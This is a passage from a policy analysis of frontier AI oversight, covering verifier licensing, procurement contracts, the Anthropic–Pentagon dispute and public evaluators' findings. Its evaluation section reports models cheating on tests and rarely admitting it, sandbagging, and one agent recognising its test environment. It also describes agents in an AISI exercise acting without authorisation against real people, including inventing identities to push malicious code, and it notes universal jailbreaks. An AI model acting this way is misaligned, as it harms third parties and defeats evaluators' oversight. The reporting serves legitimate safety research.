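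| Change in Gujarat | Provision in the FRONTIER Act | Difficulty with few developers |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The developer retains its own verifier | Few verifiers to assign, and each needs time to learn a company's systems |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | Rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding | Little; a levy on developers could pay for it |
| Random back-checks | The Under Secretary may order a repeat assessment | Competent testers may honestly disagree |
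| Pay linked to accuracy | None | No agreed true result to compare with |

The bill forbids developers to make payment for the annual compliance audit depend on its result. An auditor may still fear losing next year's contract, and this pressure grows as its number of clients shrinks. An auditor with 50 factories as clients loses 2 per cent of them when one leaves. If five developers divided their business among three verifiers, a verifier could lose half or all of its income if one client left.

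Central payment is probably the easiest change to copy. Random assignment is harder, partly because it removes the customer choice that Ball's market depends on. Verifiers could instead compete for assignments from the government, which would reward those whose findings held up on re-examination. In the later phase of Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan, the developer chooses one verifier and the government assigns another.

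Back-checks would also be less conclusive than in Gujarat, where an engineer could return to the same chimney, measure particulates again and compare the result with a numerical limit. Two teams testing whether a model could help build a weapon may reach different answers because one wrote better prompts or gave the model better tools. A repeat test could expose a fabricated result, but would not easily distinguish a lenient verifier from an unskilled or unlucky one.

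Fathom wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, but catastrophes are too rare to identify careless verifiers quickly. Suppose careless verification doubles each developer's yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 to 2 per cent. Across five developers, that means one catastrophe every ten years on average instead of one every twenty. The government would have to judge verifiers' methods long before it could use outcomes to tell which verifiers were careless.

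Lawsuits would add little pressure on verifiers to work carefully. The FRONTIER Act makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection may be needed to attract firms to the market, since one claim could bankrupt them. But this immunity covers ordinary negligence, so the main sanction for careless work would be the loss of a licence.

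### The expertise needed to judge a verifier

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether every element of an applicant's plan is adequate, including its benchmarks and testing methods. Officials would later have to revoke a licence if those methods became obsolete, or if the verifier approved models whose safeguards were inadequate. They could appoint expert panels to advise on particular risks, but someone in the office would still have to choose the experts and resolve their disagreements.

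The workload would be much smaller than under direct examination. Five developers would generate at least ten reports a year. If four specialists spent three weeks on each report, and six people spent six weeks a year repeating one assessment for each developer, the work would take 300 person-weeks a year, or about seven full-time jobs.

The range of skills would require a larger staff. The bill covers chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological, and cyber weapons, as well as harmful autonomous action and loss of control. Two specialists for each of these six subjects would make twelve people. The office would also need:

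- evaluation scientists who can tell a weak test from a reassuring result
- security engineers who can judge whether a developer's access restrictions hid anything important
- auditors who can trace a verifier's income and recognise a conflict of interest
- lawyers who can defend a licensing decision in court

The office might need at least 20 to 30 people, though this rough estimate depends heavily on how often it repeats assessments. Most of the technical staff would need to be able to do a verifier's job themselves. Private verification therefore reduces the number of experts the government needs much more than it reduces the expertise each must have.

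The sponsors' plans reflect this need. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million, and allowed it to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. Sexton argues that CAISI needs at least this budget whether it reviews models itself or private verifiers do.

Ball's warning about underfunded agencies applies to the licensing office too. If the office lacked the staff to judge applications, it could approve verifiers it did not understand. It could also approve none, which would leave the largest developers with no duty to submit to verification, because the FRONTIER Act does not require them to retain a verifier until at least a year after the Under Secretary has licensed one with room for a client.

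## Contract or statute: the dispute over using agreements to set safety rules

Resident examiners and compulsory private verification both require an Act of Congress, but a government can change what it buys, and on what terms, without one. Supporters of regulation by contract therefore see purchasing as a way to set safety rules for frontier AI now. Critics think a purchase contract is the wrong place for public rules. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over two contractual limits gave both sides new evidence.

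### Setting rules by buying

The most detailed scheme of this kind comes from RAND, a US research organisation. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketched several for AI. In one of them, developers would need authorisation before federal agencies could use their models. The White House budget office would create the requirement by policy memorandum, officials would write it into the procurement rules, and GSA would run it as an extension of FedRAMP. It would work as follows:

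1. The developer establishes which of three impact levels applies, depending on how sensitive the data is and how much harm a failure would do.
2. It submits a plan showing how it will meet the security standards for that level.
3. An outside assessor audits the developer against the plan.
4. The programme office grants authorisation.
5. The developer reports incidents, scans its systems for weaknesses and renews the authorisation periodically.

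If the developer falls short, officials first require a corrective plan and can then suspend or revoke the authorisation.

RAND's scheme would cover more of a developer's systems than federal purchasing does today. Agencies already use some frontier models through approved cloud services, so a developer can sell to government without applying the full set of security controls to the systems where it builds its models. However, the scheme deals with theft and tampering and does not address whether a model is too dangerous to release.

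Mitch and colleagues rate the authorisation scheme "medium" for the security it would achieve and for likely compliance. They rate a statutory regime "high" on both, though it would burden industry more. A statute covers every developer above its threshold. Authorisation covers only developers that want federal business, and some may forgo that business if the requirements become too strict.

In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026), a law professor at the University of Alabama, accepts this narrower coverage in order to get something done. US policymakers see AI as a race with China and have little appetite for mandates, but companies and legislators rarely oppose rewards. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" under which firms that lead on safety would get priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance and access to government datasets for safety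 research. A tax credit for customers who choose certified systems could also influence foreign developers. Arbel's precedent is the American tax credit for energy-efficient goods, which led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products.

There is a case for using contracts even if Congress is willing to legislate. Researchers still know too little about what makes a model safe, and Arbel expects incentives to produce some of the knowledge that a good statute would need. A buyer can also try a requirement in one year's contracts and replace it in the next, while a mistake in a statute may last for decades. But knowing so little about safety also makes it hard to decide which companies to reward. Arbel notes that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability, so a purchasing preference based on them could favour the most powerful models rather than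 the safest.

Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, list procurement among four market mechanisms that could make AI safer, alongside insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence. They start from the difficulty that customers have in measuring the risks of AI, and express the value of an AI investment as

RAV = *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, *E*(*X*) is the expected return, *σ*(*X*) is its standard deviation (how widely the results may vary) and *λ* is the buyer's aversion to risk.

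Suppose an agency with a *λ* of 0.5 is comparing two systems. The first has an expected benefit of $10 million with a standard deviation of $4 million, and the second has an expected benefit of $9 million with a standard deviation of $1 million. Subtracting half of each standard deviation leaves $8 million for the first and $8.5 million for the second, so the agency should buy the second. Without reliable information on how often each system fails, it would see only the expected benefits and buy the first. Standard disclosure terms could supply that information.

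In this formula, however, *E*(*X*) counts only the buyer's own returns unless someone adds the harm to other people. An agency that buys a scheduling tool loses little if the developer carelessly helps another customer with a weapon. A central author could write terms that account for such harm, which an individual buyer has little reason to do. Moreira Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect the public.

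Common terms also strengthen the buyers' bargaining position, because many safety measures cost a developer about the same however many customers ask for them. Suppose an outside audit of a developer's safeguards costs $20 million a year, and a hundred agencies each bring it $1 million in annual profit. No single agency could obtain the audit by threatening to leave, but together they account for $100 million of profit. This works only if the agencies hold to the term, because if each can waive it, the developer can sell to those that do.

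### Why procurement lawyers object

*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) calls regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". Tillipman, who directs procurement law studies at George Washington University, objects that agreements bind only the parties that sign them. Officials and companies negotiate these agreements, and can later narrow them, without the public deliberation that comes with legislation.

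The remedies also tend to come too late. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that disagrees with the government must usually keep performing and bring a claim afterwards, which normally yields money. Many military AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules, so the parties have only the remedies they negotiated. A model may also reach the military inside another company's product, as Anthropic's Claude did through Palantir's Maven system. The limits on its use may then depend on a separate agreement between the two companies.

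Tillipman is writing about a supplier that wants to restrain the government, whereas a safety contract would restrain the supplier. The government has stronger remedies in that case, since it can order changes or end the contract whenever it chooses. But ending a contract stops only the government's own use, so a developer that had broken a promise about its safeguards could still sell the model to everyone else. The government may also depend on the product too much to give it up. Tillipman cites a report that military commanders relied on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use its legal powers to keep the technology until it had a replacement.

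Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes regulation by contract from the buyer's side, using the UK as the example. The method assumes that the public buyer is in a stronger position than its supplier, and that the buyer makes the rules and the supplier follows them. Sanchez-Graells argues that neither assumption necessarily holds for AI, because the buyer relies on standards that industry led in writing, and the supplier has the upper hand in setting the contract's benchmarks and controls the self-assessments that follow. A department could therefore require "industry-standard" testing and learn only that the supplier passed a test of its own choosing.

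The buyer also has to police both the company that supplies the system and the public office that uses it. Suppose a benefits agency buys a model on condition that a human reviews every refusal of a claim. The supplier may deliver exactly what it promised while the agency, short of staff, lets the reviews lapse. The official responsible for enforcing the contract works for the agency that is breaking the condition.

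Sanchez-Graells proposes an independent authority to pursue the aims of AI regulation and protect individual rights and collective interests when the public sector uses AI. Because it would be neither customer nor supplier, it could act against either. In the benefits case, it could investigate the agency even if the agency made no complaint. Its job would differ from that of the proposed central body, and because it would cover only public-sector AI, it would not deal with a developer's conduct towards private customers.

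Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* for legislation instead of contracts. He thinks a company may refuse to sell for purposes it dislikes, but that elected institutions should decide how the military uses its tools. By his analogy, Lockheed Martin should not choose the missions of the F-35 fighters it sells. If one company insists on a limit, the government can buy from another, so in his view only legislation creates limits that survive a change of supplier or president.

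### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's military usage policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

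In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law predated what AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

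On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

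Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and on 3 March he signed formal designations under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, by thezvi, reproduces the email, in which Michael asks for one change to the surveillance clause, from "only as permitted under" to "in accordance with". The first wording arguably requires a law that permits the activity, while the second might require only that no law forbids it.

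OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Hegseth's statement on 27 February. It accepted "any lawful use" and stated its limits in terms of existing laws and military policies. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google then signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. By 2 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced new wording under which, "consistent with applicable laws", the military would not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI added that defence intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services.

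Tillipman finds two weaknesses in the amendment. Its reference to applicable laws lets the government interpret the limit, at least until a court disagrees. The word "intentionally" may also exclude incidental surveillance from that limit. For example, if an analyst asks the system to map a foreign network and the answer profiles several hundred Americans who had contact with it, the Pentagon could say it never intended to monitor them.

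OpenAI relies more on its technical controls. It runs the model only in the cloud, uses filters it can update, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. Such controls could stop a forbidden use as it happens, which a contract clause cannot do. But the parties have not publicly settled what happens if a filter blocks something lawful, and in a January memo Hegseth told the department to use models free of constraints that may limit lawful military applications.

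### The two court cases

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, and the courts reached opposite results.

| Law | Court | Result | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on sensitive military systems | Federal district court in San Francisco | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | Open contractual limits are not sabotage by an adversary, and the government was retaliating for Anthropic's speech |
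| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), on federal purchasing generally | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 | Training restrictions into a model can count as "manipulating" it, whatever the motive |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had abandoned its original claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. She also found that the company's public criticism had driven the sanctions. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts lawfully.

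The D.C. Circuit applied a broader definition. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this does not require malice, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updated versions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim and attributed the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

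Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues instead that a vendor able to withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if it means no harm.

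According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their military work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of government. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

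Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November. The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Michael said the same day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

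### Lessons about contracts and about one administration

Much of the conflict came from the choices of particular officials. An ordinary buyer that disliked Anthropic's two limits would have let the agreement end and bought elsewhere. The three-day ultimatum, the order to every agency and the ban on unrelated business with contractors were not normal contract remedies. Another administration might never have used them, so they are weak evidence that regulation by contract generally leads to such conflict.

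Other problems in this case would recur under any president. When several suppliers compete, a government can replace one that insists on a limit, as Rozenshtein had predicted a week before OpenAI signed. Anthropic also could not check whether the Pentagon kept to the limits. Similarly, a public buyer could not check whether a developer kept a promise to train its models safely if the contract gave nobody a right to inspect.

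OpenAI's amendment supports both sides of the argument about speed. Under pressure from employees and customers, the parties repaired a contested term in about three days, much faster than a legislature usually acts. But the public learned of the new wording from a memo that Altman posted on social media. The full agreement was not published, so outsiders could not tell how its terms fit together or what would happen if a party broke them.

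The D.C. Circuit's interpretation of FASCSA falls between the two groups. One administration sought it, but every later one can use it unless the full court or Congress changes it. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so a broad reading could expose any of them to exclusion from military work. A safety template might require such refusals, for instance of help with biological weapons. A developer could then point out that the government had signed a contract requiring them. That would probably protect the developer better than a usage policy the government never wanted, but not completely, because the majority deferred to what the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary".

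The dispute also suggests that a public buyer's leverage comes less from the value of its contract than from its power to threaten a developer's other business. The $200 million agreement was minor for Anthropic, which went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The wider sanctions threatened its business with other customers and, according to Anthropic's evidence in San Francisco, could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, but it still did not give way.

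### What a central template would fix

A central template largely answers the objection about weak bargaining. The best evidence is Hegseth's order, which was in effect a template because a central office wrote a single term for every AI contract in a very large department. OpenAI accepted the term. The order removed safety limits, whereas the proposed contracts would add them, but the method of bargaining is the same. The order's success depended on the term being compulsory and on the department having rival suppliers. A city with an optional template and only one suitable product would have neither advantage.

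A standard contract can also remove most of the inconsistency, at least among the offices that use it. But two central bodies can still write conflicting templates. If a civilian template required a developer to restrict its model and a military template treated that restriction as a defect, the developer would have to maintain separate versions or give up one of the customers.

Sanchez-Graells's complaint about industry standards is harder to settle. A public evaluator with its own tests could give buyers benchmarks that the supplier did not write, which is a large part of the case for combining evaluation with contracting. But the buying agency would still have a conflict of interest, so an independent authority, or at least an inspector from outside the agency, would have to police how the agency uses the system.

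A standard template does little to make safety rules set by contract more legitimate. The central body could improve on private negotiation by publishing its drafts, inviting comments and explaining its choices. But the text would still reflect the preferences of whoever controlled the body, and a successor could reverse it as quickly as Hegseth changed military policy in January. Wide use of the template makes this worse, because one decision changes the terms everywhere it is used. On 27 February, GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi within hours of the president's order. Congress could reduce the danger by setting minimum safety terms that no official may remove. Rozenshtein notes that Congress already regulates military purchasing in detail.

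Like GSA's clause, even a perfect template would bind only developers that sell to government. Taking away a company's public contracts, the strongest penalty, would also release it from most of the safety terms in them, so the government would lose contractual control over the developer it trusted least. Terms covering contractors' use of AI would reach some developers indirectly, but probably only for government work, since Judge Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to ban unrelated business.

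Purchasing terms are therefore a reasonable way to govern the state's own use of AI and to try out safety requirements, but duties that every frontier developer must meet need a statute. Contracts may still have some influence on companies that haven't signed them. Arbel expects that practices which spread through incentives could become the standard of "reasonable care" in negligence cases, and a court could then hold those companies to them. That would help mainly after someone had been hurt and had sued.

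## What public evaluators can find out about a developer

Someone has to check whether a developer meets its safety duties, whether those duties come from a statute or a contract. An evaluator can study what the developer's models can do, how well their safeguards hold, and how the company manages risk. AISI and CAISI have learned a great deal about models, and AISI has also learned a great deal about safeguards, but they have published very little about how the companies are run.

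### Models, safeguards and companies

| Object | Example of a question | Access the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model carry out a cyberattack without help? | The released model for a minimum estimate; a version with reduced safeguards for a fuller one |
| Safeguards | How long does an expert need to extract forbidden instructions? | The product as customers receive it, with its filters on |
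| Risk management | Would the company delay a launch after a bad result? | Internal records, staff, and the models it uses in-house |

Evaluators test capability on versions with reduced safeguards, which developers supply. Those versions can't show how well the public product resists misuse, so evaluators have to test safeguards separately, on the public product. Neither kind of test shows what the company did with the results.

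A developer could still be dangerous even if all its models passed their evaluations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes several failures that don't depend on a model's properties. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a hostile state steals it and trains its own models. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures.

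Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a company's best model is a skilled autonomous agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, while a weaker model has that knowledge. Each could pass its own test. A company with ten models in use has 45 pairs to check, not counting larger groups or the tools attached to the models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks rather than drug manufacturers. A manufacturer can do little to make a medicine riskier once it has left the factory, but a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product because its safety depends on continuous monitoring. They would therefore apply the law to companies rather than to individual models, for instance to companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each company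 might have to regularly disclose any major new capability it had found in its systems, so nobody would need to decide whether an update counts as a new model.

They concede that this approach would miss dangers from smaller developers if the most harmful capabilities spread widely. Tests of individual models would then matter more, especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

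### What capability tests have found

CAISI announced in May 2026 that its more than 40 evaluations had included leading unreleased models. Outsiders can learn little from most of these evaluations. NIST's list of the center's publications in mid-2026 shows only a handful of model evaluations, and Transformer reported that the administration had stopped the center from publishing more in June.

The most detailed public example is CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that CAISI could run on cloud hardware without the developer's help. CAISI used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) covering cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and committed to them before seeing results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that a faulty set-up was not lowering the model's scores.

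DeepSeek's figures made the model look about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The results for four of the benchmarks suggest why the two estimates differed:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
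| PortBench (CAISI's unpublished software test) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (CAISI's cyber test) | 71% | 46% | 32%, estimated from a sample |

DeepSeek's model nearly matched Opus 4.6 on well-known tests but fell well behind on tests that the evaluator had built. DeepSeek may have reported the benchmarks that suited its model, or the model may have been trained on public test questions. Either way, a buyer who relied on the developer's figures would have overestimated the model. This is good evidence for having a public evaluator that writes its own tests and keeps some secret.

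To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. On the published scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

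AISI, the British evaluator, reached a somewhat different estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On cyber tasks alone, it found that the model performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The two bodies agree that the model trailed the frontier, and their estimates of the gap can both be right because they used different tasks.

AISI has published more about general trends. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour. By mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time. The best success rate also rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent on simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself onto other computers.

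Some of AISI's tests measure how much a model adds to a person's abilities, which matters more to a government than a quiz score. In one, people without relevant expertise tried to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times higher for those using a frontier model than for those with only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, and even the low end is a large effect. But writing a feasible procedure is only one part of making a weapon, and the published result is not an estimate of the chance that a real attacker would succeed.

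These findings go out of date quickly. In December, AISI said models still struggled with realistic multi-stage cyberattacks. By the following spring, GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's attack simulations from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every eight months. At that rate, models at the end of a one-year contract could handle tasks nearly three times as long as at the start. AISI has since found that the doubling has sped up.

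A capability score is a minimum estimate of what a model can do. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, can greatly affect the score. AISI spent two weeks improving its scaffolding and raised one model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold could also match the old one's results with about 13 per cent of the computing budget. In 2026, AISI reported that raising the usual limits on computation changes both a model's measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. An attacker with more time and money than the evaluator may therefore get more out of the same model.

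### Breaking the safeguards

AISI tests safeguards by attacking them. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to answer a wide range of requests that it should refuse. It has found one for every system it has tested.

The effort needed to break a system's safeguards varies enormously. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known trick. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. A novice would probably need far longer. Both systems could be broken, but the second would have deterred many more people.

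Evaluators can learn more about a company's choices from safeguard tests than from capability tests. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort and money each company puts into its defences. A company whose model is very capable but easily broken has probably neglected work that a competitor managed to do.

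Good protection in one area may not extend to others. Companies have concentrated on biological misuse, and AISI often found it much easier to get past the same model's safeguards on other subjects. Users of open-weight models can easily remove the training that makes a model refuse and switch off any separate filters. A statement that a developer's safeguards "passed" means little unless it specifies the product, the kind of request and the amount of effort the attackers spent.

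Transformer reported in July 2026 that the system cards (developers' published accounts of a model's testing) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI, the American center. This is good evidence that a public body can find flaws in the most advanced models. It is weaker evidence that CAISI found nothing, because some of its work is classified and a developer could not publish it.

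CAISI has examined the security of foreign products. In an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, it reported security shortcomings, censorship and weaker performance. AISI has begun to test something closer to a company's internal practices. In July 2026 it described early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI systems. This work depends on the companies' cooperation and covers one of the many controls that a bank examiner would expect to see.

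### What the evaluators missed

A model can get a good score by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, describes cyber tests in which models had to find a hidden code by hacking a simulated system within set rules. Every model in the analysis sometimes broke the rules, for instance by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the computer that ran the test. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

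If a model solved 50 of 100 tasks but cheated on 14 of them, its real success rate would be 36 per cent. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to remove such cases and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. But it cannot rely on the models to identify cheating, because they often did not mention it in their written reasoning and, when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had less evidence to review for those models. Cheating seriously affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models.

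The opposite danger is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly to hide what it can do. AISI has confirmed that models can do this when told to, and that its detection methods work less well on larger models and harder tasks. By late 2025 it had found no model doing so unprompted. The concern has grown since, because models may recognise a test. In April 2026 an agent that AISI had placed in a sealed test environment worked out AISI's name, inferred a staff member's identity and reconstructed some of AISI's recent research.

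The most serious lapse involved AISI's own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which seven models attempted cyber challenges over 122 runs, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. The worst-behaved agent, which ran Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

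The activity began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI stopped the tests within an hour. Nobody had set up monitoring of the agents as they worked. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. It also found that faulty instructions had made some tasks look impossible, which may have encouraged the agents to break the rules.

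A clean result from a few runs proves little. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. AISI recorded no such behaviour in the other five models, which had 44 runs in total, or about nine each. But a model with nine clean runs could still misbehave in up to 28 per cent of runs, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That calculation also assumes independent runs, and these were not fully independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used.

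AISI learned quickly from the failure. By 28 September it had built a simulation of this kind of attack and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted it more often than earlier OpenAI models. It is also checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. Evaluators can write a good test for a danger once they have seen it, but the first case may surprise them too.

OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents of their own in 2026. AISI concluded from the pattern that capable agents inside research systems can cause harm, as can criminals who misuse public products. Testing a model doesn't show an evaluator how the developer uses agents internally. Without a right to inspect, the evaluator depends on the company to disclose such incidents.

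### Outside rankings of the companies

Private groups have tried to judge the companies themselves, mostly from public documents. The most comprehensive attempt is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, publishes twice a year. The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence and gave letter grades in the areas they knew. The institute averaged their grades into a grade for each area and then an overall grade.

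Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The index covers things that testing a model cannot reveal, such as who inside a company can stop a launch. But its reviewers could not check whether the companies' accounts were true, and they had too little information to judge how well each company protects its models from theft. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire. xAI, which had answered before, did not, and its grade fell from D to F. A reader cannot easily tell how much of that drop is due to worse safety rather than less disclosure.

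Some indicators also measure agreement with the institute's aims. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential, so the gap between OpenAI's score of 2.28 and Google DeepMind's 2.01 could reflect a real difference or one strict reviewer.

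Other rankings are narrower. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks, while AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, covers their work on catastrophic risk. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose. Agreement between these rankings and the Future of Life Institute's index is only modest confirmation, because that index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence and AI Lab Watch's record of safety research.

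### Judging each developer by the others

A public evaluator with better access could produce a better ranking, and a regulator might then reward or penalise companies according to their place in it. Economists have a well-developed theory of regulation by comparison. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, addressed the problem that a local monopoly has little reason to cut costs if the regulator will simply lower its price to match. Shleifer's solution was to base each firm's price on the costs of similar firms. In its simplest form, the price for firm *i* among *N* firms is

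*p*ᵢ = (sum of the other firms' costs) / (*N* − 1)

This formula leaves out a firm's own costs, so the firm keeps whatever it saves and has a strong incentive to become efficient. The regulator does not need to know what an efficient firm would spend, because the other firms' costs provide the evidence. Shleifer saw a similar scheme in Medicare, the US health programme for older people, which pays hospitals a set amount for each type of case. Regulators have also compared British water companies in this way.

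The attraction for AI is obvious, since nobody knows exactly how safe a well-run developer would be. Applying the formula to the Future of Life Institute's scores for the five American companies gives these results:

| Developer | Score | Average of the other four | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1.57 | +1.09 |
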